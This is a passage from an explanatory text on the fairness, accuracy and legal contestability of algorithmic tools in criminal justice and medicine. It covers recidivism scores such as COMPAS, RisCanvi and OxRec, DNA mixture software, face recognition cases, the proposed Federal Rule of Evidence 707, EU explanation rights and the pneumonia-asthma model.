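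$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times\text{TPR}$$

Take two groups of 1,000 people, and let the PPV and TPR both be 0.6 in each.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The score identifies the same share of reoffenders in both groups (equal TPR), and the same share of flagged people reoffend (equal PPV). But someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. Better weights cannot remove this conflict unless they eliminate false positives. A designer who equalises the false positive rates, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group, must let the PPV or the TPR differ between them.

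The same arithmetic shows that the difference in base rates produces most of the Broward gap. If black and white defendants had both had the county's overall PPV and TPR, their false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%, compared with the actual 45% and 23%.

The dispute was mainly about which measure matters. Northpointe measured how often people with a given score reoffend, which is what a judge reading the score needs to know. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares more about the chance of being flagged anyway, which is what ProPublica measured. Chouldechova calculates the effect of unequal false positive rates under a simple policy in which flagged defendants get a longer sentence. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the extra sentence multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added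 twelve months, black defendants in Broward who would not have reoffended would serve on average about two and a half months more than their white counterparts.

Both sides also used arrests to measure crime. If police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference in base rates reflects policing. A score can then be well calibrated to arrests while overstating how often black defendants offend. ProPublica's data cannot show how large this effect is.

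### What outsiders could not reconstruct

Angwin and colleagues also found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score, even after allowing for age, sex, prior crimes and later arrests. Rudin, Wang and Coker suspected that age was responsible for the difference, because black defendants in the Broward data tend to be younger, and they tried to work out how COMPAS uses age.

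People with no known criminal history whose current arrest was their first should have the lowest possible raw score for their age. When plotted against age, these lowest scores formed a bent line, not the straight one that the formula in the guide would produce. The lowest general score fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The lowest violence score fell fastest before about age 22.

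The researchers then subtracted this estimated age effect and trained several models to predict what was left of the general score. Adding race as a feature barely helped, lowering the most accurate model's typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* goes a little too far in its criticism of ProPublica. It says ProPublica's regression assumes a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's published table sorts defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), which don't assume a straight line. The bands do treat an 18-year-old like a 24-year-old, though, and the violence score changes quickly between those ages, so age could still explain part of what looked like an effect of race.

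Secrecy kept the researchers from settling several other questions. They had none of the 12 answers on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse, so they could not tell how heavily COMPAS relies on answers correlated with poverty. Criminal history seemed to affect the scores surprisingly little, but a fault in their data could have caused that result. They also found people with long records and very low scores, including a man who scored 1 although his criminal history included cocaine trafficking and felony battery. Someone may have entered his record incorrectly, or the low score may have come from a part of COMPAS's calculation that outsiders can't see.

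Northpointe answered that the formula in its guide was an informal description, which suggests that the software does transform age in some way. It also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the role of criminal history became somewhat clearer, but they did not have enough data to go further. The company could settle the questions about age and criminal history by publishing its weights.

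### When equally accurate models disagree

A prisoner who knows every input and weight in a risk model can still ask why the authorities chose it over another that is just as accurate. Equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. Singh and Castillo (2026) measured it in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, using prison records from Catalonia, where staff have used the RisCanvi risk tool since 2009.

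RisCanvi is a logistic regression with 43 features. Twenty are fixed, such as age at the start of criminal activity, and 23 can change, such as level of education. It sorts prisoners into low, medium and high risk. Prison staff use the result in their own evaluations, which judges consider when deciding on parole.

Deciding who has reoffended is hard because courts are slow and someone may return to prison for a crime committed before the earlier sentence. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program that labelled 17,542 releases, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's training data. They built models that add up whole-number points, and required that an unfavourable fact could never lower a score. Their final test covered 1,881 people released in 2019 and followed for five years.

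They kept 78 models with nearly the same accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. If $r$ of $K$ models flag a person, the share of pairs of models that agree about that person is

$$1-\frac{r(K-r)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

Averaged over everyone in the test, 91% of pairs of models agreed, and all 78 models gave the same answer for almost 70% of people. When half of the models flag someone, only 49% of pairs agree. By Singh and Castillo's worst-case formula, 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people might agree only 54% of the time. In practice, the models mostly made mistakes about the same people and disagreed mainly about people close to the threshold.

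This result is more reassuring than those of earlier studies on the COMPAS data, perhaps because Singh and Castillo put more restrictions on their models. But the ratings of about three in ten prisoners still depend on which model the authorities choose. The points for individual features also varied widely between models, so even prisoners with a stable rating could receive different reasons for it.

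For these doubtful cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78 models, so the authorities would flag someone only if every model did. Castillo (2026) publicised the idea under the heading "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". The idea draws on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. The table gives results for the 2019 releases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly.

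| Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as currently used | 5.2% | 84.3% | 55.3% |
| CatBoost, a complex tree-based model | 46.6% | 12.1% | 70.7% |
| Single points-based model | 43.0% | 17.0% | 70.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 27.8% | 31.1% | 70.6% |

Compared with the single points-based model, the lowest-score policy would wrongly flag about 200 fewer of the 1,881 people and miss about 77 more who went on to reoffend, or 2.6 fewer wrongful flags for each extra miss. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a wrongful flag. On those figures, the policy prevents at best as much harm as it causes, so the case for it has to rest on the principle that when the state punishes people, it should resolve doubt in their favor.

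Some of the benefit may also have little to do with multiplicity. The training data included people released between 2015 and 2018 only if they had reoffended, because the others had not yet gone five years without a crime. Models trained on such data tend to overestimate risk, and any rule that lowers scores will correct for that. Singh and Castillo compared their policy with three alternatives, which were combining the models, choosing one at random, and taking the highest score. Raising the threshold of a single model might achieve part of the same improvement and would be easier to explain to a prisoner.

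### Tools in use in 2026

COMPAS remains in use in American jails and courts. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of a New Mexico jail, argues that such tools need continual retesting because the jail population changes. *Judging Risk* notes that, in federal prisons, the First Step Act relies on risk assessments to allocate programmes and determine release.

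The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use before trial, is much more open than COMPAS. It needs no interview and uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record. Its developer publishes the points for each, so a defence lawyer can check a score by hand.

Catalonia is less open with prisoners. The features RisCanvi uses are public, but Singh and Castillo say that neither prisoners nor the staff who evaluate them typically see the scoring rule. An external audit for the Catalan justice department in 2024 reported that RisCanvi missed many reoffenders and that its false positive rates differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners. In some cases, staff lowered a high score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still cited the original score when opposing parole.

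In England and Wales, prison and probation officers use the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which combines an officer's assessment with statistical predictions. In 2023, the researchers Hamilton and Ugwudike called it a black box and urged the government to open it to scrutiny.

Dutch probation services have used a tool called OxRec since 2018 when advising prosecutors and judges, according to the minister's reply in Struijs and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*. In February 2026, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026) reported that formulas in the algorithm had been swapped, so it had never predicted reoffending accurately. The inspectorate calculated that the probation services had misjudged the risk in about a quarter of their recommendations, and told them to fix the faults quickly or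 suspend the tool.

A convict reading a list of OxRec's features would have seen nothing wrong, and LIME or Shapley values would have faithfully explained the faulty calculation. Finding a swapped formula requires comparing the installed software with the intended model on cases where the right answer is known, or comparing the software's predictions with what later happened.

The inspectorate also warned that OxRec's use of income and a neighbourhood score could discriminate indirectly. The Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that OxRec makes no direct distinction by race or ethnicity and that using these two features can be justified under strict conditions. The EU's AI Act classifies recidivism prediction as high-risk, but *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, examines whether a traditional statistical tool like OxRec counts as AI under the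 Act.

### What a defendant needs to see

Defendants need a copy of every input, with its source, before the hearing. Rodríguez noticed the wrong answer only after the board had turned him down. Even if only 1% of answers were wrong, and mistakes were independent, about three in four forms with 137 answers would contain at least one mistake. Nearly one form in four would have a mistake among the 26 answers that can affect the violence score.

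They also need the weight of each input, or at least the right to a new score after a correction. Otherwise an agency can admit a mistake and dismiss it as harmless. Judges need the weights too. A judge who doesn't know how much a defendant's youth affected the score may count youth twice, and has no way to compare facts the score leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme, with those it includes.

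An overall accuracy figure can mislead when a tool works differently for different people. ProPublica found that in Broward County, 61% of the men whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, but only 48% of the women did. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which the county did not use. A woman with a high score should be able to show the judge the reoffending rate for high-risk women, along with the false positive rate for people like her. People can disagree about who counts as "like her", and rates for very small groups are unreliable, so the agency should publish the number of people behind each figure.

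Finally, the court should state who chose each threshold and what it does when a defendant's score reaches it. If Broward had detained everyone with a score of 5 or more, it would have held about six people who were not later arrested for every ten who were. Critics of ProPublica thought a higher threshold was more suitable, which would mean fewer wrongful detentions but more missed reoffenders. The data can show how many of each to expect, but a legislature or a court has to decide how many wrongful detentions are acceptable. A defendant should be able to challenge that decision separately from the score.

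## Challenging machine evidence in court

The leading American case on secret risk scores began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in February 2013. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report contained COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge cited the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

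### Why Loomis lost

Loomis argued that the use of the scores violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He could not check their accuracy because Northpointe kept the calculation secret. The scores described how groups of similar people behave, although he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case. The software also took his sex into account.

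The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). On sex, it reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored the difference would be less accurate. It accepted that a sentence based mainly on group statistics might be unlawful, but found that this judge had other reasons and would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. On secrecy, it pointed out that the inputs came from public records and Loomis's own answers, so he could check them and dispute any errors.

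The court's answer on secrecy is the weakest of the three. A defendant can confirm every input without checking the calculation. The Dutch OxRec tool used swapped formulas for years, so even correct inputs could produce wrong scores. Loomis could not prove that his score was wrong without the information he was asking for. The judges had little information either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. Her colleagues had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

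The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge has to give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual;
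- some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reason to doubt a score but no guidance on how much weight to give it. A judge who reads that some studies have raised questions about race still doesn't know whether to discount a score of 8 slightly or ignore it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the Wisconsin decision stands.

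Loomis had already been convicted. A defendant has a stronger claim to see how software works when it helps establish who committed a crime, and two New Jersey appeal rulings have recognised that claim.

### DNA mixtures and the likelihood ratio

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at about 20 locations on the genome. At each location a person has two variants, one from each parent, which laboratories label with numbers. A clean sample from one person is easy to read, but a sample from a gun that several people have handled mixes their DNA and produces a confusing set of peaks of different heights. Software such as TrueAllele or STRmix estimates which combinations of people could have produced those peaks.

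The result is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence $E$ is under two hypotheses:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(E\mid \text{the suspect contributed})}{P(E\mid \text{an unknown person contributed instead})}$$

Suppose a gun carries DNA from its owner and one other person. At one location in the DNA, the owner has variants 12 and 14, and the laboratory sees peaks at 12, 14 and 16. The other person must have a 16 and cannot have any variant besides these three. The peak at 14 is much taller than the one at 12, which suggests that the other person also has a 14. The software calculates how well each possible pair of variants fits the peak heights.

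| Other person's variants | Share of the population | Probability of these peak heights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 12 and 16 | 4% | 0.1 |
| 14 and 16 | 4% | 0.8 |

The suspect has 14 and 16, so the top of the fraction is 0.8. The bottom averages over everyone else who might have touched the gun, which gives 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.037. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.037, or about 22. The software calculates a ratio at each of the other locations in the same way and multiplies them all together, which is how experts get ratios in the millions or billions.

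The last column depends on the programmer's model of how DNA behaves in the laboratory. If another program gave the second pair 0.4 and the third pair 0.5, the bottom of the fraction would still be 0.037, but the ratio would drop to about 14. If the same difference occurred at 20 locations, one program's final figure would be about 12,000 times the other's.

Real programs have differed by more than this. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a federal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele analysed the same item. Both results supported the hypothesis that the suspect had not contributed DNA, but STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave one between 1.2 million and 16.7 million.

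Jurors can also misread a correct likelihood ratio, taking a ratio of 1,000 to mean that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely than not to have touched the gun. If the suspect was one of 10,000 people equally likely to have touched it, a ratio of 1,000 raises the probability from 0.01% to only about 9%, so other evidence is still needed to show that the suspect did.

### State v. Pickett and the source code

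Prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with murder over a 2017 shooting in Jersey City and relied on TrueAllele's analysis of DNA from a handgun and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the program's source code, the text its programmers wrote. Mark Perlin, whose company Cybergenetics sells TrueAllele, replied that the program had about 170,000 lines and that reading them at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The company offered to let a reviewer inspect the code, but only if the reviewer took all notes by hand and accepted liability for $1 million if anything leaked. The trial judge refused to order anything more.

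In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court reversed that decision. It held that when the prosecution relies on novel DNA software, a defendant who shows a particular need can inspect the code and the records of its design, testing, bugs and changes under a protective order. The order limits who may see the material and how they may use it. To judge the need, a court considers whether the defence has a rational basis for the request (including expert support), how specific the request is, and how well an order can protect the company's property.

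The court had examples of what such a review can uncover. In a federal case in New York, Judge Valerie Caproni had ordered the city's laboratory to give the defence the code of its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. Nathaniel Adams, the defence's expert, found that the program dropped some data from its calculations in ways its users might not notice. The laboratory stood by its results. In Australia, a coding fault in STRmix had affected likelihood ratios in 60 Queensland cases.

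The court in *Pickett* gave the defence a chance to test TrueAllele before a judge, but did not exclude the result. Its ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. In 2015 a California appeal court refused a similar request for TrueAllele's code because the defendant, Martell Chubbs, had not shown that he needed it. That reasoning puts defendants in Loomis's position, since it is hard to identify a likely fault in a program without seeing its code.

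### Face recognition and the candidate list

A face recognition system converts each photograph into a long list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person should yield similar lists. Police submit an image from a crime scene, called the probe image. The software compares the probe's numbers with those of every photograph in a database, gives each comparison a similarity score, and returns a ranked list of candidates. An analyst reviews the list and may pass one name to detectives.

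The top candidate in a face recognition search is the most similar person in the database, who may not be the culprit. If the culprit has no photograph in the database, every candidate is innocent. Suppose that photographs of two different people score above the system's threshold once in 100,000 comparisons. A search of 10 million driving licences would then return about 100 innocent people.

In 2018, someone stole watches worth $3,800 from a Detroit shop. The Michigan State Police used face recognition to compare a blurred still from the security video with licence photographs, and an old licence photograph of Robert Williams came ninth in the results. Detroit detectives put it in a line-up of six pictures and showed them to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not been in the shop during the theft. She picked Williams. Police arrested him outside his home in January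 2020, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours before prosecutors dropped the case. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up based only on such a result.

The line-up did not independently confirm the software's result. The software had searched millions of faces for people who looked like the man in the video, so a witness who compared Williams with the same video was likely to see a resemblance. A lawyer with the candidate list could have asked why detectives had passed over the eight people ranked above Williams.

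The New Jersey appeal court that decided *Pickett* considered a search of this kind in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). After an armed robbery at a shop in West New York, a state intelligence centre ran an image from the security video and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York City police, where an analyst chose a still, ran another search and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two witnesses later picked him out of photographs. His lawyers asked for the software's name, maker, source code and error rates, details of the database, the original image and any edited versions, the other candidates with their scores, and the analyst's qualifications.

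Prosecutors did not plan to show the jury the software's result, which they treated as a lead they no longer needed now that they had witnesses. The appeal court still ordered disclosure, because the search had brought Arteaga to the witnesses' attention and its reliability therefore affected how far a jury should believe them. The other candidates the search returned might also include the real robber.

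The request for edited images matters because the probe image, the one police submit to the software, may not show the suspect. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (Garvie, 2019) reports that New York detectives' picture of a suspected beer thief was too poor to produce useful candidates. They thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they ran a photograph of Harrelson and arrested a man from the resulting list. The probe image would have revealed this substitution immediately, but an explanation of how the software compares faces would not have.

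### A federal rule for machine evidence

*Pickett* and *Arteaga* concern what the defence may see, whereas Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs what expert testimony a jury may hear in federal court. The rule requires that testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts and apply reliable methods reliably to the case. An expert who relies on software has to satisfy the rule, but a party who offers the software's output alone, or through a technician, may be able to avoid it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a face recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button".

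Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules. The committee agreed in November 2024 to close the gap. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gives a program's conclusions about DNA samples as an example of what the committee had in mind. In June 2025, the committee above it voted to publish a draft Rule 707. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reports that only the Justice Department voted against.

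The 2025 draft required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a human. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the papers for its *May 7, 2026 Meeting* (2026). Many commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on expert testimony already cover complex computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). A written statement in the packet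 for the committee's *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objected to reusing vocabulary written for human experts and urged the committee to define separate standards for machine opinions.

The most troubling objection was that the rule might backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative public-interest law firm, argued that the rule's text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Other critics worried that a written procedure for presenting AI output without an expert would invite people to do so. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", and she is right that rejecting the rule would still allow it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that prosecutors and others were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed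 the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*).

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft.

| | 2025 draft | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Machine-generated evidence, except from simple scientific instruments | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Reliability test | Refers to Rule 702's four requirements | Writes out the same four requirements |
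| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required, to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence |
| Exception | None needed | In exceptional circumstances, a court may accept other proof of reliability |
| Notice | None | The other side must have reasonable notice and a fair chance to respond |

The redraft uses a 2020 statute's definition of artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Read literally, this definition covers a points-based score that anyone could add up on paper, so changing the label may not have narrowed the rule as much as its critics wanted.

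An explanatory note that accompanies the redraft deals directly with black boxes. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should in most cases find that the party offering it has failed to prove the method reliable. But that party can overcome the problem if an expert describes how the developers trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs. The note also tells judges to consider whether:

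- the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- someone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- the system keeps records that allow others to reproduce or audit the output;
- independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it;
- the opposing party has received as much information as a human expert would have to disclose.

These are sensible questions, but Rule 707 would have helped none of the defendants described above, even if their cases had been federal. The rules of evidence don't govern sentencing, where judges see COMPAS scores. An expert normally presents DNA results, so Rule 702 already applies. And when face recognition only leads police to a suspect, prosecutors can leave it out of the trial and call the eyewitness.

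The committee decided to put the redraft before technical experts and lawyers, together with a draft rule on deepfakes, rather than send it out for further comment. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) lists the meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston. On 16 October, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that fabricated recordings could become a challenge for the courts. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 had faced a dispute over such a recording.

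Rule 707 is not in force, and its prospects look poor. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May, before the October meeting, that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project, amid complaints about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. For now, federal judges have to apply rules written for people and simpler machines to AI output.

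### The right to a glass box

Under the redraft, an explanation is one way to prove reliability, and good test results can take its place. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, and Cynthia Rudin argue that defendants are entitled to more. They say the government should have to use interpretable models, which they call glass boxes, in criminal cases unless it can justify a black box.

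Garrett and Rudin argue that interpretable models, such as short rule lists and scorecards, can perform as well as black boxes or better on the kind of data that criminal justice uses. Judges and legislators tend to assume that secrecy or complexity improves predictions, and therefore that a right to an explanation would make the public less safe. Criminal justice data are full of errors, which people can spot more easily if they can follow how the model uses the data. If the black box is no more accurate, the state has little reason to limit the defendant's rights to due process and to confront the evidence. Garrett and Rudin also see no reason why a vendor's commercial interest in secrecy should outweigh someone's liberty.

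Developers of forensic software reply that source code is a poor guide to reliability. Programs such as TrueAllele try huge numbers of possible explanations for a DNA mixture, partly at random, so nobody can predict the result for the DNA on a particular gun by reading the code. The developers argue that a jury needs to know how often the program implicates the wrong person, and that tests on mixtures with known contributors measure this directly. People accept medicines on the same basis, without a full account of how they work. The developers add that a company will not spend years building such software if a competitor can obtain the code through a criminal case.

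Validation is the best evidence of how often a method fails, but only under the conditions of the test. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology found DNA mixture software well supported for up to three contributors, provided that the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. It called for more testing of harder mixtures by people independent of the developers. The number of tests also matters. A program with a true error rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 tests.

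Code review and testing find different faults. A program may depart from its published method only under rare conditions that the tests never included, and a reviewer can search for the code responsible without reading all 170,000 lines. Defendants therefore have good reason to ask for both, and for a working copy of the program to run on their own test samples.

The trade-secret argument is weaker, because companies routinely exchange confidential material in lawsuits against direct competitors, under protective orders with penalties for leaks. Wexler (2018) points this out in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* and argues that criminal courts should give trade secrets no special privilege. A defence expert poses less of a commercial threat than a competitor. Secrecy may help a company recover its costs, but a government that wants the software can pay for its development and require disclosure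 in the contract.

The effect of a right to a glass box would depend on the tool. The right is easiest to defend for risk scores, because the Public Safety Assessment already works with nine facts and published points. Experts can understand the statistical method used for DNA mixtures, so access to the code and test data would remove much of the problem. Face recognition is the hardest case, because the most accurate systems are large neural networks and no scorecard can compare two faces. A strict rule might keep face recognition evidence out of court. Police could still use the software to find suspects, and defendants would still need the disclosure that Arteaga won.

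### Explanation rights in Europe

European law gives people a general right to an explanation, but its protection for criminal defendants is patchy. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that are based on the output of a high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools that police use to evaluate evidence or assess the risk of reoffending, and systems that identify people remotely from their faces.

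Article 86 of the EU AI Act places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system, such as a police force or a prison service, not on the company that built it. Because the user may know very little about the model, the Act requires developers to provide instructions and information about accuracy. But a prison service still can't say how much weight the model gave a factor if the supplier never disclosed it. National law may also restrict the right to an explanation, and Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides an equivalent right.

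Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so defendants will probably have to wait for it too. Since February 2025, the EU has banned using someone's personality or profile alone to predict that they will commit a crime.

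The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the 2025 ruling on the refused mobile phone contract. Austrian law had generally denied access if this would reveal a trade secret. The judges ruled out such blanket refusals, so a court or regulator must decide in each case how much the customer may see.

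That resembles the arrangement in *Pickett*, where a judge decides how the defence can see secret material without making it public. But the ruling may not help someone accused of a crime, because the GDPR doesn't cover police and prosecutors when they investigate or prosecute offences. A separate directive does, and its right of access lacks the GDPR's wording about the logic of automated decisions. A European can therefore demand a better explanation of a refused phone contract than of a police risk score, at least until the AI Act's rules apply.

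### What makes an explanation contestable

A defendant can contest an explanation if it contains a specific claim that an independent expert could show to be wrong. Neither "The software found a strong match" nor a general description of neural networks contains such a claim. For the two kinds of evidence in the New Jersey cases, useful disclosure would include the following.

| | DNA mixture | Face recognition |
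|---|---|---|
| Input | The laboratory's raw data | The original video, the chosen still and every edit |
| Settings | Software version, hypotheses compared, assumed number of contributors | Software version, database searched, similarity threshold |
| Full output | The result of every run | Every candidate, with rank and score |
| Test results | Error rates for mixtures with as many people and as little DNA | Error rates for images of similar quality and people of similar age, sex and ethnicity |
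| Retesting | A new run with different assumptions | A new search with a different still |

The settings of DNA software are easy to overlook. An analyst often has to enter how many people contributed to a mixture, and changing the number from three to four can change the likelihood ratio considerably. Rerunning the software with the other number works like a counterfactual explanation, since it shows whether the evidence depends on a choice that an expert could reasonably have made differently. This doesn't require the source code, though the defence may need the code to find out why the result changed.

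Defendants also need money for an expert and early access to the material. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the US Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas accounted for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state ones. The redraft of Rule 707 requires notice only from a party that intends to offer AI evidence at trial. A defendant who accepts a plea offer in the first weeks might never learn that a computer had ranked eight other people above them.

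## Medical prediction models and the errors they hide

Hospitals can check a model more easily than courts can, because they usually learn within days or weeks what happened to a patient. But medical records show what doctors did as well as how ill the patient was, and a model fitted to those records can fail to separate the two. This caused faults in well-known models for pneumonia, sepsis, care planning and chest X-rays, though each looked accurate on at least one standard measure.

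### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still refused to try them on real patients, because a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015).

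The model's rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could therefore have sent home people who needed intensive care.

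The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to remove it, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have counted pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression, in which they could simply change the weight on asthma.

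Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same research, about 11% of whom had died. The inputs were 46 features, from age and medical history to blood tests and X-ray findings. The output was the probability $p$ that the patient would die:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, $f_j$ is a curve showing how much each value of feature $j$ raises or lowers the risk, and $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The software chose ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms. A reader can plot each term as a graph, and a patient's score is the baseline plus one reading from each graph.

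A baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a predicted risk of 10%. For an 86-year-old who is average in every other way, the age curve adds 0.35, which raises the predicted risk to 14%. If the asthma term subtracted 0.3, the same patient with asthma would have a predicted risk of 10%. If a doctor then reversed the sign of that term, the predicted risk would be 18%.

The real asthma term was negative too, and anyone who looked at its graph could see the problem. Caruana and colleagues could delete the term or redraw it without changing the other 55. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is far harder to read.

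Other graphs looked suspicious. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the 1990s neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody knew because the rule-based system had produced no rule about it. The heart rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the data contained no readings in that range. Staff had apparently treated such rates as normal, and the dataset recorded them as zero.

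Measuring accuracy would not have exposed the asthma fault. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that assigned a lower risk to asthma patients predicted their deaths more accurately. The model would also have scored well at another hospital if that hospital sent asthma patients to intensive care. To find the fault, someone with enough medical knowledge had to be able to read the model's asthma term and object to it.

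Deleting the asthma term only partly repairs the model. It gives asthma patients an average risk, which is still too low if they would do badly at home. Setting a higher value requires outside evidence, because the data contain few asthma patients who went without treatment. Wheezing, another of the 46 features, may carry part of the same pattern. Every curve in the model has a milder version of this problem, because it describes deaths among people who received the care their doctors thought they needed.

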